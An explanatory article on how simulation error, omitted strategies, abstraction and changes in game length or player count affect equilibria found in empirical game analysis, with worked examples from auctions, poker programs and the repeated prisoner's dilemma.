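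Even the small example's 43,659 runs would take about 35 years of processor time at seven processor-hours each, as in the computer-manufacturing tournament. Wellman and colleagues report two ways to reduce that time. One was to correct for changes in consumer demand, which caused much of the noise in that tournament. The analysts estimated how payoffs varied with demand and adjusted each run's payoffs for it, which cut the simulation required by up to half.

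The other way is to use Bennett's inequality, which uses the payoffs' variance as well as their range. In the three-player example, if no payoff has a standard deviation above 0.1, about 173 runs per profile are enough. With the largest variance that the range allows, Bennett's inequality requires about 1,725 runs, slightly more than Hoeffding's. An analyst rarely knows the variance, and having to estimate it offsets some of the reduction in runs.

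The tolerance also helps explain why Wellman and colleagues found so many spurious equilibria at 100 runs per profile in their random auction games. They set the tolerance for each number of runs with a version of Bennett's inequality, so it was widest at 100 runs. When payoffs are uncertain, a wide tolerance makes it less likely that a real equilibrium is missed, but it also lets in more false candidates.

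### Guarantees are often far too cautious

In another example from Wellman and colleagues, two bidders compete for two goods, and each bids a fraction of either 0.3 or 0.7. The game can be solved exactly, so the estimate can be checked. Wellman and colleagues built an empirical game from only 20 runs per profile. In its one symmetric equilibrium, each bidder uses 0.3 with probability 0.35. Bennett's inequality guaranteed, with 95 per cent confidence, only that no payoff was wrong by more than about 5.63. By the argument above, the equilibrium's true regret could have been as high as 11.26, but it was actually 0.01.

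Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that a single example might owe something to luck. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020) ran a broader test in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*. They generated games with known payoffs, added random noise to imitate a simulator, and estimated each game from 10 to 160 samples per profile. They then measured the true equilibria's regret in the estimated game, which the theorem limits to 2ε. Across ten classes of two-player games, with 60 games in each class, the average of the largest regrets was consistently below the limit. The inequalities have to hold even for the worst distribution of noise and the worst combination of errors, which these games did not have.

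Bootstrapping gives a less pessimistic estimate. The analyst builds a new table by sampling at random from the payoffs already collected, with repeats allowed. The regret of the reported equilibrium in this table is one estimate of how much error sampling noise might have introduced, and repeating the procedure gives a distribution. Wellman and colleagues did this 50 times for the two-bidder game. The average regret was 0.24, the median was 0.16 and the 95th percentile was 0.72. All three are much closer to the true regret of 0.01 than the guaranteed limit was. They report that Wiedenbeck and co-authors, who proposed the method for empirical games in 2014, often found it well calibrated.

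But bootstrapping has no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. Suppose a driving strategy causes a serious crash once in a thousand runs. There is a 90 per cent chance that 100 runs will include no crash, in which case no resampled table will include one either. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the crash, provided the analyst made the payoff range c wide enough to include the crash's payoff. It is therefore the safer method, though slower, when rare disasters dominate the payoffs.

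### Spending fewer runs on hopeless profiles

If a player would clearly gain a lot by leaving a profile, the profile can't be an equilibrium, so there is little point in estimating its payoffs precisely. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald used this idea in an algorithm that samples in rounds and prunes (stops sampling) what it can already rule out. For pure equilibria, it prunes individual profiles. For mixed equilibria, it prunes a strategy only if another is clearly better whatever the other players do, because a profile that is not itself an equilibrium may still contribute to the average payoffs at a mixed equilibrium.

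In random games with two players and 30 strategies each, pruning under the rule for mixed equilibria used about 16.7 million samples, compared with 28.4 million for sampling everything equally, and it produced a tighter error bound. With five strategies each, pruning used 830,000 samples and the uniform method 540,000, because a doubling schedule used more samples than it saved. Pruning also helped little in Grab the Dollar, a game in which many profiles give a player the same payoff, so few strategies are clearly worse than others.

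Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, later found an error in the guarantee for the pure-equilibrium rule. In their counterexample, only one player has a choice, between actions worth 2 and 1. The target error is 0.2, so under the guarantee, any profile with an estimated regret up to 0.4 should have a true regret of at most 0.8. The algorithm prunes the worse action early, which leaves its estimate at 1.45. After further sampling, the estimate for the better action settles at 1.8. The worse action then has an estimated regret of 0.35, which is within the 0.4 limit, but its true regret is 1, which exceeds the 0.8 bound.

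The algorithm is still guaranteed to miss no pure equilibrium, but the guarantee about the other profiles on its list did not hold. Mishra and colleagues repaired it with stricter pruning rules, some of which used up to 50 per cent fewer simulator queries than an algorithm that stops sampling a payoff only once it is accurate. One of the new rules also covers mixed equilibria, but an analyst who uses it must accept profiles with a regret of up to 4ε, instead of 2ε, to be sure of including them all.

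### The list may be long and contain distant profiles

In one simulated game, 20 players each choose between two strategies, and the payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a game has on average one exact pure equilibrium, but about 32 pure profiles with a regret of 0.1 or less. If the simulated payoffs are only known to be within 0.05 of the real ones, any of these profiles could be a real equilibrium, so an analyst must report them all to be sure of not missing one.

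Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) prove in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibrium* that, for any ε above zero, the share of games with a pure near-equilibrium (an ε-equilibrium) approaches 100 per cent as the number of agents grows. The share with an exact pure equilibrium approaches only about 63 per cent. Finding a pure near-equilibrium in a simulation with many agents is therefore very little evidence that the real game has an exact one.

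Some near-equilibria are also far from any exact equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) gives an example in which each player has a good strategy and a slightly worse one. Say the good one earns 1 and the other 0.9, whatever the opponent does. In the only equilibrium, both players always use the good strategy. A player who uses the worse strategy half the time earns 0.95, a regret of 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits behaviour that differs from the equilibrium half the time. In games played over many rounds, a small tolerance can admit even stranger behaviour.

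An analyst can safely discard some of these profiles. A tolerance of 0.05 allows for payoff errors of up to 0.025, which are too small to make the worse strategy as good as the better one, so the half-and-half profile is not an equilibrium of any game the analyst needs to consider. Mailath and colleagues noticed the same problem with mixed profiles that put a small probability on a bad action. The analyst can exclude such profiles by requiring a well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every strategy that a player uses with positive probability earns within ε of the best available. The half-and-half profile fails this test because the worse strategy earns 0.1 less than the better one.

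Balcan and Braverman prove that in two-player games, the well-supported 2ε-equilibria of a game are exactly the equilibria of all games within ε of it. The proof that equilibria of these nearby games are well-supported 2ε-equilibria resembles the earlier one. For the converse, let M be the most a player could earn against the opponent's strategy in a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium. Every strategy the player uses earns between M − 2ε and M. Changing payoffs by at most ε can bring each of these to exactly M − ε and every unused strategy to M − ε or below. After the same adjustment for the opponent, neither player gains by switching, so the profile is an exact equilibrium of the altered game.

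If the analyst knows only that the payoffs are accurate to within ε, any well-supported 2ε-equilibrium might be a real equilibrium, so the list must include all of them to guarantee that none is missed. All 32 profiles in the random game stay on the list because a pure near-equilibrium is always well supported.

### Games in which near-equilibria stay close

In *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) point out that if near-equilibria are far from exact ones, predicting play may be impossible even in principle. To rule this out, they define a game as (ε, Δ)-approximation stable if all its ε-equilibria lie within distance Δ of a single exact equilibrium. The distance between two strategy profiles is how much probability a player would have to move between strategies to turn one profile into the other, using the larger of the two players' figures.

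In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 if they match while the other wins 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. If one player's probability of choosing heads differs from this by 0.1 (60 per cent, for example) and the opponent's differs by no more than that, at least one of them has a regret of 0.085 or more. Play must therefore be close to the equilibrium when both players' regret is small. In rock-paper-scissors, Awasthi and colleagues find that Δ is four times ε for values of ε up to one sixth, so in a profile with a regret of 0.01 or less, both players are within 0.04 of choosing each option a third of the time.

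If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and some player leaves a strategy unused at equilibrium, moving a probability of ε to that strategy creates a regret of at most ε. So Δ cannot be smaller than ε in such a game, which limits how close near-equilibria can be.

The larger limitation is that all near-equilibria must lie near a single equilibrium. The drivers' game fails this condition for any small Δ, because keeping left and keeping right are as far apart as two profiles can be. Balcan and Braverman call the condition quite restrictive and replace it with one that allows several equilibria. A game satisfies their condition if every equilibrium of any game within ε of it lies within Δ of one of the original game's equilibria. In one example, two people can each stay at home for a payoff of ½ or go to one of several meeting places, where they get 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. This game has many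 equilibria, but if its payoffs are accurate to within 0.05, every real equilibrium lies within 0.2 of a simulated one.

For such a game, the analyst does not need the long list, because every real equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of an exact equilibrium of the simulated game. The condition is a version of upper hemicontinuity that specifies the size of the safe range, which the general theorem could not do. Using this condition requires knowing Δ, however, and Balcan and Braverman give a method for measuring stability only for constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome.

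Stability also helps with the search for mixed equilibria. Checking every pure profile is simple once the table is complete, but the mixed near-equilibria usually form an infinite set, and finding even one equilibrium of a large two-player game is computationally hard in the worst case. For sufficiently stable games without too many equilibria, Balcan and Braverman show how to find a finite set of near-equilibria that includes one close to each exact equilibrium. The search time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of strategies, but much more slowly than exponentially.

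### The sampling bounds stop at the simulator

The 2ε theorem holds for payoff errors from any source, but Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities bound only the sampling error. Suppose the sampling error is at most 0.05 and the simulator's payoffs differ from the real ones by up to 0.1, so the total error is up to 0.15. To be sure of missing no real equilibrium, the analyst must accept every profile with a simulated regret of up to 0.3, and an accepted profile could have a real regret of up to 0.6. Even unlimited simulation runs would reduce these figures only to 0.2 and 0.4.

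An analyst who considers only sampling error would set a tolerance of 0.1 and could miss a real equilibrium, even while correctly claiming 95 per cent confidence about the simulator's game. Bootstrapping has the same limitation because it reuses the simulator's payoffs. So do the experiments in which true regret fell far below the guarantee, because the "true" game in each was either the one being sampled or an exact solution of it. Estimating the simulator's own error requires payoffs observed outside it, such as profits from actual auctions. Even those payoffs do not give a usable ε when real players have a strategy that the simulator omits, because there is no simulated payoff for that strategy to compare with the real one.

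## What happens when the simulation leaves out strategies or merges situations?

Even when every simulated payoff is exact, omitting a single strategy can produce an equilibrium that no longer holds once players can use that strategy. Wellman and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose a number from 1 to 4. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, and the other player's payoffs follow the same rule.

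| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Other chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Choose 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Choose 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Choose 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose a simulator omits the option to choose 4 but has every other payoff right. Choosing 3 is then always best, so the only simulated equilibrium is for both players to choose 3. This equilibrium is strict with a margin of 1, so it would remain an equilibrium under any payoff error below 0.5. In the real game, however, either player can gain 5 by switching from 3 to 4, so the simulated equilibrium is spurious. The only real equilibrium is for both to choose 4, which the analyst misses.

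### Adding strategies can only raise a profile's regret

Let X be the set of strategies in the simulation and X′ a larger set that contains it. For any profile σ that uses only strategies in X,

$$\text{regret}_X(\sigma)\ \le\ \text{regret}_{X'}(\sigma).$$

Giving players more strategies to switch to cannot reduce their largest gain from switching. In the number game, the profile in which both players choose 3 has a regret of 0 when the options are 1 to 3, and a regret of 5 when 4 is also available.

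A profitable deviation permanently refutes a candidate equilibrium, because adding strategies to the simulation cannot lower its regret. For the refutation to hold in the real game, real players must be able to make the same switch, and if the simulated payoffs may be wrong by up to ε, the gain must exceed 2ε. Failing to find a profitable deviation is much weaker evidence, because the next strategy the analyst tries might be profitable. Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium "confirmed" once the analyst has checked every deviation from it within the chosen strategy set, which leaves strategies outside the set untested.

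The inequality applies to a fixed profile. As the analyst adds strategies, the equilibrium changes, and its regret in the full game can rise or fall. In the number game, if the analyst starts with 1 and then adds 2, 3 and 4 in turn, the successive equilibria have regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0 in the full game, so the first two additions increase regret even though they make the simulation more complete.

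### Growing the strategy set one best reply at a time

Instead of listing strategies by hand, an analyst can search for the ones that would upset the current equilibrium. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and co-authors introduced in 2003, works as follows:

1. Start with one or a few strategies for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game that these strategies form.
3. For each player, find a best reply to that equilibrium among all the strategies of the full game.
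4. Add the best replies to the small game and return to step 2. Stop when no player gains by using them.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best reply is paper. With rock and paper available, both players choose paper in equilibrium, and the best reply is scissors. With all three available, both players choose each a third of the time in equilibrium. No strategy beats that mix on average, so the algorithm stops.

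Zhang and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* why the algorithm must end at an equilibrium of any finite game. In each round, the algorithm either adds a new pure strategy or stops, and there are only finitely many to add. When it stops, no player can do better by switching to another strategy in the full game, so their regret is zero.

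However, the algorithm can need a very large number of rounds. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, each player picks a number without seeing the other's choice. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, so the best reply to any number is the next one up. If players enter a number as 20 binary digits and both start from zero, the algorithm goes through more than a million numbers one at a time. Until the last round, a player could still gain 2 by switching. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in very large games.

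In most large games, nobody can compute an exact best reply or an exact payoff table. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method, which Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2017, estimates payoffs by simulation and usually trains the best replies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that algorithms inspired by PSRO have achieved state-of-the-art play in StarCraft and a variant of Stratego. They also state that in a finite game, PSRO converges to an equilibrium given enough rounds, provided that training always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists.

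### When the best reply is only approximate

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that the double oracle algorithm ends at an ε-equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if every trained reply earns within ε of what the best possible reply would earn. But an analyst rarely knows ε. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a high-quality best reply, especially in complex tasks.

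When training finds no profitable deviation, either none exists or the training failed to find one. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore treat the regret measured with a trained reply as a lower bound on the true regret. They use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium, from earlier work by Oliehoek and co-authors, for a profile from which a search with limited resources has found no profitable deviation.

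Some analysts stop before the search runs out of profitable replies. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies the double oracle algorithm to a simulated team game and reaches only an approximate equilibrium, because the search for one side's best replies is approximate. The paper notes that analysts more commonly stop once the equilibrium payoff changes by less than some threshold between rounds. That rule would fail badly in Zhang and Sandholm's number-picking game, where both players choose the same number at each successive equilibrium and the payoff is always 0. The algorithm would stop almost at once, even though each player could still gain 2 by switching. Analysts could avoid this mistake by checking how much a player gains from the latest best reply.

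A strategy trained against a single equilibrium may also do poorly against other opponents. Lanctot and co-authors dealt with this by giving every earlier strategy a minimum probability of being used as a training opponent. Wellman and colleagues cite a study of a simple auction game in which adding even random strategies could speed up the search substantially. They report no settled answer on which opponents are best to train against.

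None of these methods can find a strategy that the simulator does not allow, such as an agreement among bidders who have no way to communicate. A neural network may also be unable to represent some strategies that the simulator allows, which would narrow the search further.

### In poker, a finer abstraction can be more exploitable

Merging situations is another way to leave out strategies. If simulated poker players cannot distinguish a jack from a queen, the simulation omits every strategy that plays the two cards differently. Poker researchers relied on such abstractions because the full games were too large to solve. They could also measure the resulting losses unusually well, because the rules of poker define the real game exactly. Any loss therefore comes from the abstraction or from solving it imperfectly, not from wrong payoffs.

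Researchers generally assumed that a finer abstraction, which merges fewer situations or drops fewer actions, would produce a stronger strategy. Computer poker competitions seemed to support this because, roughly speaking, the program based on the largest abstract game won each year. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested the assumption in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and they bet again. The higher card wins unless a player's card matches the shared card, in which case that player wins.

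Waugh and colleagues solved various abstractions of this game and calculated how much the first player's strategy would lose to a best reply in the full game. The table gives this exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In every row except the last, players know only whether the shared card pairs their own.

| What both players know about their private card | Exploitability |
|---|---|
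| Nothing | 755.8 |
| Whether it is a king | 272.2 |
| Whether it is a jack, a queen or a king | 359.9 |
| Full game, no abstraction | 0 |

Letting players distinguish jacks from queens made the resulting strategy about a third more exploitable. Choosing the least exploitable of the abstract game's equilibria hardly helped, since its exploitability was still 357.7.

Adding actions had equally uneven effects. In a no-limit version of the game, where players can choose the size of their bets, a strategy from an abstraction whose only bet was all-in had an exploitability of 238.0. Adding a bet the size of the pot raised this to 373.3. Adding a half-pot bet as well reduced it to 185.4, and then adding a bet of twice the pot reduced it to 94.0.

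Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small zero-sum game. The table gives the first player's payoffs, and the second player's are their negatives.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the first player chooses B with probability 8/9, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 5.33. If the abstraction gives the second player only a and b, choosing B with any probability of 5/8 or more is an equilibrium strategy, and each of these strategies guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c to the abstraction makes B less attractive. The only equilibrium strategy is then to choose B with probability 6/11, which guarantees just 3.27 in the full game. The guarantee falls because the first player shifts towards A while the abstraction still lacks d, the action that punishes A.

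In one case, a finer abstraction for a player never makes that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. The game must be two-player and zero-sum, and the opponent must have every option of the full game. Solving such a game finds the player's strategy with the best worst case against all real replies, and giving the player more strategies to choose from cannot lower that worst case. But a game in which even one player has every option is usually too large to solve.

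The experiments show that the opponent's options can matter much more than the player's own. Exploitability was 5.7 when only the player was limited to all-in bets, but 247.7 when only the opponent was. This is one small game, but it suggests that developers should worry more about what simulated rivals cannot do than about refining their own agent.

### Bounds on the loss from abstraction

Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, express the loss as a sum. Suppose an analyst finds an ε′-equilibrium of an abstract game and translates it into strategies for the original game. The result is an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with

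$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon' + \text{mapping error} + \text{merging error}$$

for the player with the largest total. The mapping error reflects differences in payoffs and probabilities between the original game and a version of the abstract game in which players forget nothing. The merging error reflects differences between the situations that the abstraction then combines. The theorem covers any number of players and does not require a zero-sum game, but the abstract game must never return players to an earlier decision point.

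Both errors depend on the strategies the analyst finds and on a best reply in the original game, so the analyst can't calculate them when designing the abstraction. Earlier bounds avoided this problem by assuming that merged situations have similar payoffs, similar probabilities for chance events, and the same sequence of decision points and actions leading to matched outcomes. Under such assumptions, Kroer and Sandholm (2014) bounded the loss by a constant multiple of the payoff error. Their 2016 bound, which allows abstractions that make players forget information they once had, also grows with the height of the game tree. The best abstraction methods used in practice do not satisfy the assumption about sequences.

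Without that assumption, the loss can be large even when the payoff error is zero. One of Kroer and Sandholm's counterexamples starts with one of four equally likely deals. The first player sees the deal and either ends the hand with almost nothing at stake or lets the second player guess "left" or "right". The second player wins 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. "Right" is correct in deals 1 and 3, and "left" in deals 2 and 4. The second player knows only whether the deal is among the first two or the last two. These two situations have identical payoffs for every guess, so the abstraction merges them.

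In an equilibrium of the abstract game, the first player ends the hand in deals 1 and 4 and continues in deals 2 and 3. The second player cannot distinguish deal 2 from deal 3, so they guess at random and win nothing on average. In the original game, the second player could work out the deal. If the hand continues and the deal is one of the first two, it must be deal 2, because the first player would have ended the hand in deal 1. The same reasoning identifies deal 3. The second player would therefore always guess correctly and gain ½ on average over all four deals. The two situations differ only in what the opponent's behaviour reveals, so comparing payoffs cannot detect the difference.

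### How exploitable were the poker programs?

Full-scale two-player no-limit Texas hold'em can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best reply. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces local best response, a substitute that needs much less computation. It tracks the probability that the opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and updates these probabilities after each action using the opponent's actual strategy. It then picks the action that would earn the most if the opponent either folded at once or the hand continued with no more betting. Because local best response plays legal poker, its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best reply, so they are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

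Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competitions of 2013 to 2016, plus one that distinguished every card but had few bet sizes. The table shows how much local best response won against each program, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 750.

| Program | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds |
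|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 574 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 2,429 |
| No card abstraction | −536 | 2,403 | 1,607 |

Against its worst opponent, each of the four competition programs would lose at least four times as much as it would by folding every hand. The competition results did not reveal this. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016, and no match among the top three had a margin above 24 on the same scale. All three used the same general method, so their results against one another were little evidence that they were close to equilibrium. Slumbot beat Act1, even though Act1 was the least exploitable of the four.

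Most of the loss came from merging cards. Local best response won thousands even in the first column of results, where it used bets that the programs' own abstractions almost always included. The program without card abstraction was vulnerable to bets that its abstraction left out. Local best response won 2,403 by using those bets, while a full best reply using only the bets in the abstraction would win just 90.

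The same table shows that a failed search for weaknesses can be misleading. Against Hyperborean 2013, local best response won 619 when it could bet in every round and 5,062 when it waited for the last two, because betting early gave up information it would have gained later. Against the program without card abstraction, it lost 536 using bets for which the true exploitability was 90, so an analyst who relied on that test alone would have found no weakness.

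### Abstraction combined with solving during play

Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, still began with an abstraction. Kroer and Sandholm note that it also refined its set of actions and used real-time subgame solving, which computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand during play. This lets the program model the situation it faces in more detail than a fixed abstraction allows. Developers of deployed agents could similarly add an unforeseen action to the simulator and solve again, but only after they have noticed the action and can estimate its payoffs.

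Merging cards remains part of the method. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a critical component of DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, three programs that defeated top professionals. Fu and colleagues show that the leading card-merging methods ignore how a hand developed. Once all five shared cards are visible, these methods can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hand, although about 2.4 billion hands differ by more than a relabelling of suits. A new method that includes the hand's history can distinguish about 639 million classes, and it consistently did better in their experiments. But they acknowledge that finer distinctions do not strictly guarantee a better strategy.

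### When a smaller set of strategies is enough

*Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy sets. The result concerns a sequence of increasingly accurate approximations, so an analyst with a single simulator also needs to know how much the omitted strategies matter.

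Suppose every omitted strategy has a substitute in the simulation, and replacing one with the other never changes any player's payoff by more than η, whatever the other players do. If the simulated payoffs are exact, an equilibrium of the simulated game then has a real regret of at most η, because an omitted strategy earns at most η more than its substitute and nobody gains by switching to the substitute. Conversely, replacing both players' strategies in a real equilibrium of a two-player game with their substitutes lowers each player's payoff by at most 2η and raises the payoff from any switch by at most η, so the new profile has a simulated regret of at most 3η. If η shrinks to zero as the analyst adds strategies, accepting near-equilibria of the simulated game will therefore capture every real equilibrium in the limit.

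In the opening example, the best substitute for 4 is 3, which earns 5 less against an opponent who chooses 3. So η is 5, which equals the real regret of the simulated equilibrium. Neighbouring bids in an auction are often much closer substitutes, so leaving some of them out may do little harm. But an agreement among bidders about who will win may have no close substitute among independent bids, and adding more bid levels would not make up for leaving it out.

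## What happens when the simulation changes the length of the game, the number of players or the grid of choices?

Agents that will deal with each other for years may train in runs of a few hundred rounds. Analysts also replace thousands of drivers with an infinite crowd, or a continuous range of bids with a list of round numbers. In some very simple games, such changes can make the simulated equilibria differ from the real ones, even when the run is very long, the crowd very large or the list very fine.

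### A long game can differ from an endless one

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so in a single round both players defect and get 0. If they know they will play 100 rounds, both defect in the last one because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Both also defect in round 99, since the other player will defect in round 100 whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome at any known, finite length.

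Without a last round, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Suppose both players use a trigger strategy, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 3 and nothing afterwards. Neither player gains by defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

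A simulator with a fixed, known number of rounds therefore cannot produce this equilibrium, however many rounds it has. Conversely, if the simulator has no fixed end but the real contract expires on a known date, cooperation is an equilibrium only in the simulator. To simulate an endless game, an analyst can stop each run at random. A 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round gives players who do not otherwise discount future payoffs the same incentives as an endless game with δ = 0.99.

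Accepting near-equilibria also brings cooperation back. Roy Radner used this idea in 1980 to study collusion among firms with long but finite lives, and Mailath and colleagues illustrate it with the payoffs above. Number the rounds from 0 to N and let both players use the trigger strategy. If δ is above ½, defecting before the last round costs more than it gains. Defecting in round N gains 1, which is worth δᴺ at the start of the game. The trigger strategies are therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever

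$$\delta^N < \varepsilon.$$

For δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, N must exceed ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so it must be at least 459. Each player's total payoff, discounted to the start, is then about 198, and defecting at the end would add less than 0.01. A 100-round simulation is much too short, because δ⁹⁹ is about 0.37, well above ε.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) proved a general version for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, first published in 1983. Every such equilibrium of the endless game is a limit of ε-equilibria of truncated games as the horizon grows and ε shrinks. The limits of such ε-equilibria are also equilibria of the endless game if the distant future has little effect on payoffs. Discounting ensures this if the payoff in each round is bounded.

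Without that condition, longer simulations can lead to the worst possible answer. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, a single player may stop in any round t for a reward of δ⁻ᵗ − δᵗ. Discounted to the start of the game, that reward is worth 1 − δ²ᵗ, so stopping later is always better, but a player who never stops gets nothing. If a simulator cuts the game off after a fixed number of rounds, the best plan is to stop in the last one. As the cut-off gets later, these plans converge to never stopping.

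### When do players count the gain from defecting?

Mailath and colleagues object to measuring every gain from the start of the game, because a player who reaches round 459 gains a full 1 by defecting, not 0.01. They propose a contemporaneous test, in which a player's possible gain, measured at the moment of the decision, must be at most ε. For any ε below 1, players who use pure strategies must defect in the last round, and the backward argument leads to defection in every round, no matter how many rounds the game has.

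Their reason is that the test matches uncertainty about payoffs. They prove that any pure profile that passes it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs in each round differ from the model's by less than ε/2. No payoff error below 0.5 could make cooperation worthwhile in the last round, so an analyst who thinks the errors are smaller than that has no reason to expect cooperation in that round.

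Radner also considered a test between these two, which measures the gain at the time the player decides but averages it over the remaining rounds. With 100 rounds left, a gain of 1 averages 0.01 a round, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows players to cooperate until about 100 rounds remain and then defect.

For software, the right test depends on when someone can change the strategy. If the owners of two programs fix them permanently before the first round, the relevant gain from a last-round defection is the one measured from the first round, which is less than 0.01 out of 198. If a developer can retrain one of the programs in round 450, the gain measured from that round is about 0.91. An equilibrium that holds only when gains are measured from the first round is therefore a poor forecast for agents that keep learning.

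Payoff errors also accumulate in longer games. With δ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every round can add up to 1 over a long game. The earlier rule of accepting twice the payoff error then means accepting a regret of 2. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer rules out cooperation in the last round, which an error of 0.01 a round could never justify.

### Replacing a large crowd with an infinite one

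Games with many players are hard to solve, so economists often assume a continuum of players, each too small to affect the total. A player then needs to respond only to the distribution of everyone's choices.

Carmona (2004), in *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, proved that a profile is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when it is a limit of approximate equilibria of ever larger finite games. In general, a small share of the players in these finite games may have a lot to gain by switching strategies. If the number of possible actions is finite, the approximate equilibria can be chosen so that no player has much to gain.

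In Carmona's example, players choose between two actions, such as using one of two messaging apps, and each gets a payoff equal to the share of players who chose the same one. With a continuum of players, an even split is an equilibrium because one person's switch doesn't change either share. With 100 players split evenly, each gets 0.50 and could get 0.51 by switching, so the regret is 0.01. In general, the regret at an even split is one divided by the number of players.

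But 100 adaptive players would not stay evenly split. After one switches, those left on the smaller app get 0.49 and could get 0.52 by switching, so the incentive to switch has tripled to 0.03. The small regret at the even split is enough to start a shift that ends with everyone on one app.

Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, use exact equilibria instead of approximate ones. Their players choose from a continuous range of actions, and payoffs vary smoothly with a player's own action and with a few summary statistics, such as the average action of the others. Every equilibrium of the game with a continuum of players is then a limit of strict pure equilibria of some sequence of finite-player games. This is because a slight change in the continuum game can make any of its equilibria strict, and a strict equilibrium persists in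 all finite-player games that are close enough.

None of these equilibria is therefore merely a product of assuming infinitely many players. However, a particular game with 1,000 players may not have an equilibrium near each of them, because the theorem guarantees only that some sequence of finite games has equilibria that approach them. Lower hemicontinuity would require this of every sequence of games that converges to the continuum game.

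Carmona and Podczeck also describe a game in which a near-equilibrium is misleading. Each of n players picks a number between 0 and 1, and everyone receives the average. If all pick 0, a player who switches to 1 gains only 1/n, or 0.001 with 1,000 players, so this is nearly an equilibrium. Yet picking 1 is better for each player whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone picks 1 and earns 1 instead of 0. With a continuum of players, a single choice has no effect on the average, so every profile is an equilibrium and the model can't be used to predict which one will occur.

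### Equilibria that depend on noticing one player

Mean-field games extend the continuum to situations that change over time, such as traffic, where each driver's position depends on earlier decisions. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) shows that, in the class of games it studies, an equilibrium of the mean-field game is an ε-equilibrium of the game with N players, with ε going to zero as N grows. The converse is false, and the paper gives a counterexample based on the prisoner's dilemma. With finitely many players, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation because a single defection changes what the others observe. That effect vanishes with infinitely many players, so nobody retaliates and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

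A mean-field simulation can miss collusion among a few firms. A simulation with few players can instead predict collusion that a large real population would not sustain. For example, if players see the share of defectors only to the nearest per cent, they will notice one defector among ten players but not one among a thousand, so the threat of punishment fails even though the population is finite.

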